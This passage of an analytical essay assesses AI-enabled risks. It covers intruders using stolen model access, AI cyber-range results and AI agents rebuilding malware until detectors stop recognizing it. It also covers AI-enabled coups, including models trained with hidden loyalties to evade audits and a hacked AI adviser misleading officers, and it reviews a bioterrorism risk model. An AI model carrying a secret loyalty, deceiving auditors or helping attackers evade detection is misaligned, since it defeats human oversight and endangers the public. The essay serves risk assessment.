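AI had replaced most of the crew, but the intruders still needed an AI model, and the companies that host the best models can refuse them service. Several got around this by stealing access from paying customers. The French-speaking activist ran the whole campaign for a month on stolen access, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's account for roughly three weeks. The customer is billed and the activity appears under the customer's name, so checking who opened an account doesn't stop an intruder who takes it over later.

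Access to the strongest models was harder to steal. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, so its cases show what people could do with the weaker ones. This is probably both evidence that the safeguards on the stronger models work and a warning about what will happen when open-weight models catch up with them.

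The intruders also relied on luck, or on nobody looking. Fagerland found the October hacker because the hacker had left Cairn, a free program for running groups of AI agents, open to the internet. Fagerland found about two dozen such installations being used for malicious purposes and could watch what the agents did. The amateur had copied his agents onto someone else's server, and the owner noticed, downloaded everything and gave it to the researchers. The amateur had also asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name and location.

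An AI agent can expose its user, as a human accomplice can by talking, because it usually keeps a log. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by the security research group Cisco Talos, explains that agents leave records of their instructions on the machines where they run. Talos has collected a large number of these records. They give investigators a new kind of evidence, which can be more complete than a witness's memory. But this evidence is useful mostly after the fact, and a careful person can delete a file more easily than silence an accomplice. As with the three conspiracies that Grimes studied, we know about the people in these records because they were exposed, so they are likely to be more careless than the ones we don't know about.

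### A test on a hardened network

The October hacker could try 1,200 sites and break into whichever were weak. An attacker who wants to break into one particular, well-defended organization can't choose a weaker target. The UK AI Security Institute has tested AI on this problem with simulated company networks. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to get through its earlier network, The Last Ones. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had left a way in. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

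The AI Security Institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger defenses and no deliberate way in. The institute published the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for each model.

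| OpenAI model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which happened to be the average cost of a breach in October too. Nobody helped the models during the attempts. Both Astra models did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses, which the institute had not seen models do on its networks before. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/12), or 78 percent, by the same reasoning as for a century without an attack. That is still very high, but it applies only to this network under these conditions.

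The conditions favored the models in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automatic defenses but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One standard protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones, but it had no users to trick, so in that respect the test may have been harder than a real attack.

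Of these conditions, the lack of defenders matters most to the question of who would notice. A model that works for 15 hours may leave many signs, and the test can't show whether a competent security team would have spotted them in time. The institute also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money or a person steering the agent could improve on them.

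In other tests, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra problems on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any at the highest level, which Irregular calls elite. The best-protected targets may therefore still be out of reach for a person whose only helpers are AI. I would be reluctant to rely on that for long, because the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold up for much longer than it did.

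### Defenders have AI too

Kelly's reply on The Technium is that as AI becomes able to replace a villain's helpers, society can use the same AI to "identify, block, and prevent this kind of abuse". He doesn't develop the point, but there are good reasons to take it seriously. Defenders know their own systems, can work openly, and have far more money than a loner. They also tend to get the strongest models first. OpenAI gives approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests, and Anthropic studied its most capable model's hacking abilities before offering it to the wider public.

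But attackers can still have an advantage when defenders have the same tool. Suppose better defenses had cut the October hacker's success rate from one in twelve to one in 120. He would still have broken into ten companies, at $500 each. An attacker who doesn't care which companies he breaks into needs only the weakest ones, and they are the least likely to have used AI to protect themselves.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It treats the attacker's expected success as a function F(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment, *A*, and the defender's, *D*, and increases both while keeping their ratio the same. In its models of invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, increasing both investments favors the attacker at first and the defender later.

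Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good. When investment is low, the attacker benefits from gaps in the defense. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, further investment on both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this pattern may also hold for defense against swarms of drones, but probably not for missile defense.

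A simplified version for software shows the same rise and fall. Suppose a program has *n* flaws that would each let an attacker in, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with the same chance *p*, independently of each other. The defender fixes every flaw he finds. The attacker can use a flaw if he finds it and the defender doesn't, which has a chance of *p*(1 − *p*), so

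chance that the attacker gets in = 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^*n*

Better AI raises *p* for both sides. The table uses ten flaws, and in its last column the defender fixes only 90 percent of those he finds before the attacker can use them.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes all he finds | Attacker gets in if the defender fixes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
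| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |

If the defender fixes every flaw he finds, the attacker does best when each side finds half the flaws, and Kelly's reply becomes more accurate as both sides find more than that. If one fix in ten comes too late, the attacker's chances fall much less. If the defender fixes half or less of what he finds, the attacker's chances never fall, however good both sides become at finding flaws. The model also leaves out new software, which keeps adding flaws for both sides to find.

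*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* similarly objects that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organizations that invest in defense. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favors, since the right policy either way is to push it toward defense. That is reasonable advice for a government, but someone estimating a risk still needs to know which side it favors.

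### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

The 2026 figures suggest that AI has made finding flaws much easier and fixing them only somewhat easier. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

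Attackers have exploited about 1.4 percent of the recorded flaws, a share that has hardly changed. If that percentage is right, the number of flaws they exploit has roughly doubled along with the number found, since 1.4 percent of 100,000 is 1,400 and the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. Some of the 2026 flaws are only weeks old, and attackers may still exploit them.

Whether defenders keep up depends on who has to fix the flaws. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. A company with Microsoft's resources can evidently fix many more flaws than it used to. But many widely used programs have only a few maintainers, some of them volunteers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a critical review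 by VulnCheck, which looked at the flaws Anthropic's AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, so about 4 percent had a fix.

The final share will be higher than 4 percent, because some of the reports were recent and maintainers need time. Most of the unfixed flaws are presumably not public, so an attacker would still have to find them. But in the simplified model, better AI helps the defender only once the share reaches half, and 4 percent is far below that. Even a finished fix protects only the organizations that install it. On these figures, better AI still seems to favor the attacker in software generally, though Microsoft's own products may be closer to the point where it favors the defender.

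Kelly expects society to identify and block attackers as well as find and fix flaws. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report shows how AI can also make attackers harder to block. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognized its tools, and rebuilt any that were recognized until the products no longer recognized them. Rebuilding a detected tool used to take attackers weeks of skilled work. This group's agents did it automatically, and people stepped in mainly to adjust the process.

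Anthropic concludes that such attackers can, "at least in theory", get around new detections faster than defenders produce them. It doesn't say how often this determined whether an attack succeeded, and the state-backed group that built the system had the skill to do so. But such a system is software, so others can copy it. Anthropic reports that the method it first saw in the November 2025 campaign has since spread to every type of attacker it investigates, partly through free programs that anyone can download.

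Anthropic still caught the group, because the agents were running on Claude and the company could see what their tool was for. Security products on the victims' computers had not recognized the tool. This supports Kelly, who expects society to resist, since AI companies are part of society. Anthropic could not have caught a group this way if it ran an open-weight model on its own machines, although that group would have had to accept a model some months behind the best.

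## Repeat the assessment for people who already command an institution

Supplies and social control restrain a head of state much less than a loner. A head of state doesn't have to steal uranium or set up a false company to buy chemicals, and the police who might notice an outsider's preparations work for the state. Generals and the heads of large companies are somewhere in between. The main limit left is the need for helpers. A ruler, unlike a loner, already employs them, but still needs them to obey.

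No lone actor is known to have killed 1,000 people in a single act, but rulers have killed millions through armies and police forces that followed orders. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne found 457 attempts to seize power by coup worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or between seven and eight a year. About half succeeded.

### Why rulers need consent

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie pointed out in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, and gets everything else from the people he oppresses. He would fall if they simply stopped serving him, even if they didn't fight him. La Boétie thought they keep serving partly out of habit and partly out of self-interest. He wrote that five or six people have the tyrant's ear, 600 profit under them, and 6,000 more profit under the 600.

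The philosopher David Hume made a narrower claim in his 1741 essay "Of the First Principles of Government". He argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governors have only opinion to rely on. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume's version is more useful to an assessor than La Boétie's because it doesn't depend on the whole population. A ruler needs the consent of the people whose work he can't do without, and technology can change how many people that is.

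Another philosopher, Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, distinguished power from violence. She held that power comes from people acting together and so always requires numbers, while violence depends on weapons and other tools and is possible without numbers up to a point. Governments have nearly always had far better weapons than rebels, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use those weapons. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, arms passed to the rebels within hours. During the French student revolt of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see his generals, and Arendt thinks he won their support with concessions because orders would not have been enough.

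Arendt concludes that no government has ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. She thinks only robot soldiers could change this, because they would remove the human factor and might let "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased.

Her conclusion depends partly on how she defines power. She counts the loyalty of the secret police as power, and a ruler could have that loyalty while nearly everyone else hated him. She also accepts that violence can destroy power. Gandhi's nonviolent campaign worked against the British, but she thinks that against Stalin or Hitler it would have ended in massacre and submission.

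### Moscow, August 1991

On August 19, 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was ill and that they had taken over. In fact, they had confined him to his holiday villa in Crimea and cut off his telephones. The eight included the vice president, the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so they commanded nearly every armed person in the country. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and several hundred tanks into Moscow.

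But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, then still a Soviet republic. Yeltsin went to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced the takeover. Tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building, and a tank commander outside sided with them. The plotters planned to storm the building on the second night with Alpha, an elite KGB unit, and paratroopers. Alpha's officers refused and army commanders stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with armored vehicles. In the morning the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

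Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) helps explain why a few refusals can matter so much. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, summarizes its argument in Filan's 2025 podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to be on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do and does the same. The coup therefore succeeds if they all expect it to succeed and fails if they all expect it to fail, even if their opinion of the government is the same in both cases.

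That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. It is also why Davidson thinks a tenth of an army can take over a country when most of the other soldiers dislike the plot but don't know how many others do too. The Moscow plotters controlled state television, yet the evening news on the first day showed Yeltsin on the tank.

Officers' refusal was one reason the coup failed, but the plotters also hesitated, and none of them seems to have wanted to be responsible for a massacre. Some officers may only have been waiting to see who would win, and once the coup had failed, they had good reason to say that they had refused.

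### When the forces obey

Two years earlier, in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against demonstrators. His superiors removed him and later sent him to prison, and the 38th Army went in without him. Crowds stopped the first troops in May 1989. The leaders then brought in units from other parts of the country, and on the night of June 3 the army shot its way to Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the deaths range from several hundred to a few thousand.

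In August 2013 Egyptian security forces broke up a sit-in at Rabaa square in Cairo. The protesters supported Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, whom the army had removed the month before. Human Rights Watch documented that at least 817 people died there in one day.

Xu's refusal didn't stop the army, because other generals were willing to take his place. The Moscow plotters had no obvious replacement for Alpha that night, and other commanders were already wavering. Rulers can make refusal less likely by using troops from far away, paying their guards well and having rival forces watch each other. People are more likely to refuse when they see others refuse, as in Milgram's obedience experiments, so a ruler can also try to hide refusals from them.

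So in many countries the need for obedience is already a weak limit, and AI can't weaken it much further. This limit is strongest in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. AI might therefore make the most difference in these countries, where people feel least at risk because military coups are very rare.

### What AI could replace

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could let one person or a small group take over a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

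Soldiers, police officers and civil servants can refuse a leader's order, leak it or deliberately carry it out badly. They would lose that chance if the leader replaced them with AI systems that openly obey him. After a coup, these systems could also make strikes harmless to the new ruler, and even replace the people who had supported the coup. Davidson mentions a military coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the country returned to more democratic rule, but a ruler with enough AI workers might not need the public's cooperation.

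A leader could carry out a military coup this way only if robots could replace soldiers, the army owned enough of them, and they obeyed the leader's orders even when they were illegal. The coup might not need many robots, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Davidson thinks 10 percent of the robots might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

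That could happen without a conspiracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots during an international crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping it within the law. If AI systems ran a civilian institution such as a tax office or an electoral commission, a president could also turn them against his opponents.

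AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, most likely the head of the company that made them. Hiding the loyalty would get it past engineers, auditors and military buyers, who would refuse to build or accept a weapon that openly obeyed a company. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own products to stage a coup. He suggests that a company attempting one would need soldiers to operate the weapons and rival manufacturers to join in. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI company could act without rivals.

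A hidden loyalty is technically much harder to build than an open one. It would have to go undetected in every test, including tests invented years later if anyone kept a copy of the model. It would also have to carry over into weapons that would probably run on hundreds of different AI systems, while contractors and the military checked the designs. Davidson isn't sure this is possible. But if AI did all of a company's research, the head of the company could have the loyalty inserted without telling any employee, and each generation of models could pass it on to the next.

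Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though Forethought describes the deception as basic and easy to discover. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. Auditors' ability to find a hidden loyalty may therefore depend on how much the company lets them see.

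Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. It could do the work of the strategists, hackers and weapons engineers whom a plotter would otherwise have to recruit, any of whom might go to the press. This could happen before the army adopts robots. But the AI would have to be well ahead of both human experts and rival systems, and the plotters would still need soldiers to obey them. Davidson thinks they would most obviously use the AI to work out how to get AI loyal to them into the army. Otherwise they would have to build their own weapons in secret, which requires automated factories and rests on more speculative assumptions.

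When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent and called the number "very made up". He suggested two uncertain steps of about 40 percent each, which multiply to 16 percent. He then noticed that a coup could come through either the government or a company, so the total might be higher. If each route had a 16 percent chance and the two were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.84^2, or about 29 percent. If each step were 20 percent instead of 40, the total would be about 8 percent. The estimate shows that Davidson takes the danger seriously, but it depends too much on guesses to show much more.

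### Would a leader trust it, and would rivals have it too?

A leader who replaces his guards with AI has to trust the AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, argues that this should deter company heads in particular. He reasons that if a model can hide its loyalty to them, it might also be hiding aims of its own, and that even a 5 percent chance of that is too big a risk for someone who already has a comfortable life.

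Davidson replies that a company releasing a powerful model has already decided to accept some of this risk, and that training the model to obey its chief executive needn't add much to it. He also expects hidden loyalties to become possible before models can deceive their makers on their own, because a large research effort can teach a model to pass tests it couldn't pass by itself. But a plotter would have to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, so he would lose more if he were wrong. Davidson hadn't thought of this and agrees that it gives some hope.

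This objection probably deters cautious people. But it protects the public less than the leader, because a leader who wrongly trusts an AI can still stage a coup and lose control only afterward. Rulers have never been able to trust their guards completely either. Members of the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula in the year 41, but later emperors kept the guard.

Rivals will usually have AI too, which is Kelly's reply about villains. It's a good reply when both sides can use what they have, but it fails if one side has exclusive access. It is also weaker against an openly loyal robot army, because the government owns the robots and nobody else can install other software on them. The opposition might have an equally good AI adviser, but advice would not let it match the army's force.

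The objection is stronger if several companies supply the army. Davidson suggests that one company's system could control a robot while another's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both systems, and each company could check the other's models for hidden loyalties.

### How quickly armies are changing

Armies tend to adopt new technology slowly. In 1969, Arendt quoted a prediction that robot soldiers would make human soldiers completely obsolete "within a very few years". More than fifty years later, armies still consist of people. Activists say that drones able to choose and strike targets by themselves have had some use in conflict zones but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

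Davidson and his co-authors expect competition between countries, or the threat of war, to speed this up. The United States is now trying to move faster. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots throughout the military. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes severe technical and organizational bottlenecks in getting affordable drones to the troops. A November 30 memo set January 7 as the deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead the command, and October 1, 2027, as the date for it to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

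The command needs new legislation. If Congress doesn't act, according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This shows how urgency can become a reason not to wait for the legislature, though it doesn't suggest any plan to misuse the command.

The command will still need soldiers. Hegseth also announced new career paths for the people who will operate the machines, and those people can refuse orders. Each military service will have its own component of the command, so not everything will be under one headquarters, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

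However, a leader's dependence on soldiers can weaken long before machines replace all of them. Suppose a coup needs 2,000 soldiers, and one operator can direct machines that do the work of 50. The coup then needs 40 operators. A leader can't know 2,000 soldiers well enough to be sure of their loyalty, but he may be able to pick 40 people himself. Assessors should therefore ask how many people a military needs to exert a given amount of force, and who chooses them, instead of waiting for fully autonomous weapons.

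### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might refuse them more reliably than the soldiers in Beijing did. Forethought recommends this, along with other rules, some of which don't depend on the AI's judgment.

| Route to a coup | Who might use it | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one person | A head of state or general | Divide control among several people |
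| Military AI has a hidden loyalty | The head of an AI company | Buy from several independent developers, and train AI to refuse to insert such loyalties |
| Someone hacks the military's AI | A group with much better hacking AI than anyone else | Use AI to secure the military's systems first |
| Someone secretly builds a force | An official or company head | Government oversight of weapons development |

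Control of an army's machines can be divided in two ways. Junior officers could each command a small group, so that a general would need their cooperation to assemble a large force. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only after several people had approved the order, and perhaps with a court able to veto it. Both arrangements leave people who can refuse an order. They also make an army slower, which its commanders will dislike in a war. Davidson and his colleagues more tentatively suggest a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, and an off switch that works independently of the AI.

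Training AI to obey the law is hard because people disagree about the law most in the crises where it matters. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and cited the Soviet constitution, under which the vice president took over if the president could not do his job. A law-abiding robot in Moscow would have had to find out whether their claim was true. In a dictatorship, obeying the law may also mean obeying the dictator. The Chinese government, for example, had declared martial law before its troops opened fire.

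Someone also has to decide how the machines should interpret an unclear law. If they follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, that person has too much power. If they defer to a court or committee, its members could stage a coup themselves. If they rely on the text alone, a clever lawyer may find a loophole. Forethought suggests having the AI predict what a committee would decide if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define. It recommends testing the machines on as many strange cases as possible before an army uses them.

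Filan raises the opposite worry, that AI could make the law too hard to break. The American colonies left the British Empire illegally, and an army of machines that always obeyed the law might have stopped them. Davidson agrees that automating an army would mean deciding in advance questions that countries now settle during a crisis, such as which side the army takes if a state tries to secede.

Copies of an AI system also tend to give the same answer. Human soldiers differ, so a few may refuse an order even when most obey, and others may then join them. If every robot runs the same model, a single training decision may determine whether they all refuse or none do. That could be excellent protection if the training is right, but it leaves no equivalent of the tank commander who changed sides in Moscow. Buying from several developers would restore some variety, unless they all trained their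 models the same way.

International rules could help by limiting what armies buy. On November 21, 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, but they didn't commit to binding rules. ABC News reports that seven countries had wanted to begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks work by consensus, so any one country can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the lack of a binding commitment.

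A binding treaty would be useful if it kept an army from ever buying weapons that work without human control. The treaty itself wouldn't stop a leader who is ready to break his own constitution, but without those weapons he would still need soldiers. However, the talks concern weapons of war, so an agreement might not cover police robots. Two more years of discussion is also a long time given how fast the Pentagon is moving.

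### Hacking and the size of the plot

Robot armies may be years away, but AI can already break into a hardened simulated network, at least when no security staff are responding. Some people who study AI and politics argue that this reduces the number of people needed for a coup. A few people with a strong hacking model could disrupt communications or government services at the decisive moment, which would once have taken a team of specialists or soldiers at the telephone exchange. Anthropic first gave its strongest hacking model to selected companies and institutions so that they could repair their systems. This gives defenders a head start, but a private company decides whom to protect first.

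In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The hacked adviser serves the same purpose as the radio station in Singh's account, but it is more dangerous because each officer would seem to be getting private advice.

Still, disruption doesn't make people obey. The Moscow plotters cut off Gorbachev's telephones and controlled state television without any hacking, but they lost. Hacking might have helped them, since they left the telephones in the Russian parliament working and Yeltsin used them to rally support. But they would still have needed people to storm the building. Hacking could replace those people only if the army already had autonomous weapons that hackers could take over.

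A simple calculation shows how much a smaller group would help. Suppose that each person a plotter approaches joins with probability *a*, reports the plot with probability *r*, and otherwise keeps quiet. The people who keep quiet make no difference, so the chance that the next person who matters joins is *a*/(*a* + *r*), and

chance of recruiting *k* people before anyone reports = (*a*/(*a* + *r*))^*k*

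The table uses invented values of 30 percent for joining and 2 percent for reporting.

| People the plot must recruit | Chance of recruiting them all before anyone reports |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% |
| 40 | 8% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 2 | 88% |

If AI cuts the number of recruits from 40 to 10, the plotters' chance of getting that far rises more than sixfold, even though nobody has become more willing to join. The coup could still fail afterward, as it did in Moscow. The calculation also assumes that one report is enough to stop the plot, which wasn't true of Aum Shinrikyo.

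Informers are a threat only to people who have to hide what they are doing. A president who openly demands that the army's machines obey him, and claims that the law allows it, doesn't face that threat. To stop him, legislators, judges and officers would have to refuse before the army puts the machines into service, because afterward he may not need their consent.

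## Combine the answers into an estimate and choose which limit to strengthen

Once an assessor knows what has been stopping people, the remaining job is to estimate how likely the harm is and decide which limit to strengthen. The estimate depends heavily on how many people have the means, because even a very rare motive will turn up in a large enough population. Suppose *N* people could carry out an act, and each has the same small chance *q* of doing so in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *q*)^*N*, so

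chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The table uses an invented *q* of one in 100 million.

| People with the means | At least one acts within a year | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 million | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 99.995% | practically 100% |

Amodei reasons the same way about biological attacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes his January 2026 essay, in which he bets that an attack would not immediately follow once one becomes widely possible. But he still sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

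While *N* × *q* is well below one, the formula gives roughly that product, so ten times as many capable people means about ten times the risk. Above one, the chance of an attack levels off toward 100 percent. With a billion capable people, halving everyone's *q* would lower the chance of an attack within a year only from 99.995 to 99.3 percent, although it would still halve the expected number of attacks. So a safeguard that stops half of all attackers can prevent a harm altogether only while few people can cause it.

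The formula also assumes that people decide independently, but attackers copy each other. If attacks come in waves, there will be more quiet years than the formula predicts, and some years will be much worse.

### A model of one person starting an epidemic

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti 2025), published by the AI policy nonprofit GovAI, applies this reasoning to a single kind of harm. In its scenario, one to five people engineer a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. This is a looser definition of "lone" than one person without accomplices, and the minimum death toll is ten times the threshold for large-scale harm. The model leaves out stolen pathogens, anthrax and state programs.

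The model multiplies six factors:

- **A**, the number of people with a given level of education who could afford the equipment.
- **L**, the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory.
- **O**, the share of those who would also manage everything outside the experiment itself, such as getting the materials and avoiding the police.
- **R**, the share who would spend at least a month trying in a given year.
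- **E**, the chance that a release leads to an epidemic.
- **D**, the number of people the epidemic would kill.

This list includes most of the limits on a lone actor. A shortage of skill or skilled helpers lowers L. A DNA company that refuses an order lowers O, and so does a neighbor who calls the police.

Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. He then changes some of these estimates to represent a future in which AI helps with both laboratory work and planning.

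| Factor | Biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| L: with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O: would manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| R: with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

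In both cases E is about 20 percent and D is 2.5 million. In the baseline case, the number of biologists who could do it is 150,000 × 20% × 65%, or 19,500. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the chance that one of them tries is about 0.6 percent a year, and the chance of an epidemic is a fifth of that, or 0.12 percent. Adding the other two groups raises the chance of an epidemic to 0.15 percent a year.

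Righetti had six experts and five superforecasters review the model and give their own estimates. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Result | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
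| Reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths a year | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The right-hand column estimates the risk under two conditions, not today's risk. A randomized trial would have to find that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and judges would have to rate the attack plans that such graduates make with AI as satisfactory. The figures also assume that nobody adds safeguards. No published trial has found a laboratory effect that large, and Active Site's found no gain at all on its core workflow, though it used models from mid-2025.

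We can't tell from the historical record which column is closer to the truth. The chance of a century without such an epidemic is 86 percent at a rate of 0.15 percent a year, and still 35 percent at 1.05 percent. Over the next 30 years, however, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 4 percent at the lower rate and 27 percent at the higher.

The reviewers' figures are close to Righetti's, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they had read a draft with his reasoning and numbers before giving their own, and people tend to stay near a number they have just seen. Even so, some reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. The six experts' median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but oddly, their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They may have expected the extra attackers to make less dangerous viruses, or they may have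 been guessing at numbers too small to have any feel for.

### Reading the numbers correctly

The body of Righetti's report defines O, the operational success rate, as the share of people who get through. His summary tables wrongly describe it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". Biologists have the higher O because they can give a more convincing reason for buying what they need. The arithmetic also fits only the first definition. Righetti counts 33,000 biologists with the laboratory ability, and an O of 65 percent leaves about 22,000 who could also manage the rest. If 65 percent were stopped, fewer than 12,000 would remain. An assessor who followed the tables and raised O to represent better safeguards would get a higher risk estimate.

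Righetti also writes at one point that he settled on 50 percent for novices, but his tables use 26 or 33 percent. Using 50 percent would make little difference in the baseline, but in the AI-assisted case it would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from about 1.1 percent to about 2 percent.

Multiplying the central values in the tables doesn't reproduce all the results either. It gives 0.15 and 1.1 percent for the chance of an epidemic, close to the reported values. But multiplying those chances by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 and 28,000 deaths a year, roughly twice the figures Righetti reports.

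The main reason is that 2.5 million is a mean and the reported results are medians. Righetti gives each factor a range, and a computer draws a value from every range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. He reports the middle result. Most of the ranges have a long tail of high values, which raises the mean but hardly affects the median. If an epidemic were equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median would be 1 million and the mean 3.7 million. Righetti's range for D, from 100,000 to 10 million, implies a median of around 1 million. Multiplying with that median instead gives 1,500 and 11,000 deaths a year, much nearer to his results.

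Adding up the groups causes a smaller mismatch. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an attack at 0.35 percent for the biologists, 0.1 percent for the graduates and 0.05 percent for everyone else. These add up to 0.5 percent, but his combined figure is 1 percent. When the possible values are skewed towards the high end, the median of a sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians, because any one of the groups may be much more dangerous than expected.

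The mean is a better figure than the median for deciding how much to spend, because it gives rare disasters their full weight. Righetti doesn't highlight the mean, but it is probably several times the baseline's 2,000 deaths because both D and R have long upper tails, so quoting his medians as the average harm understates it.

### Ability and the wish to kill

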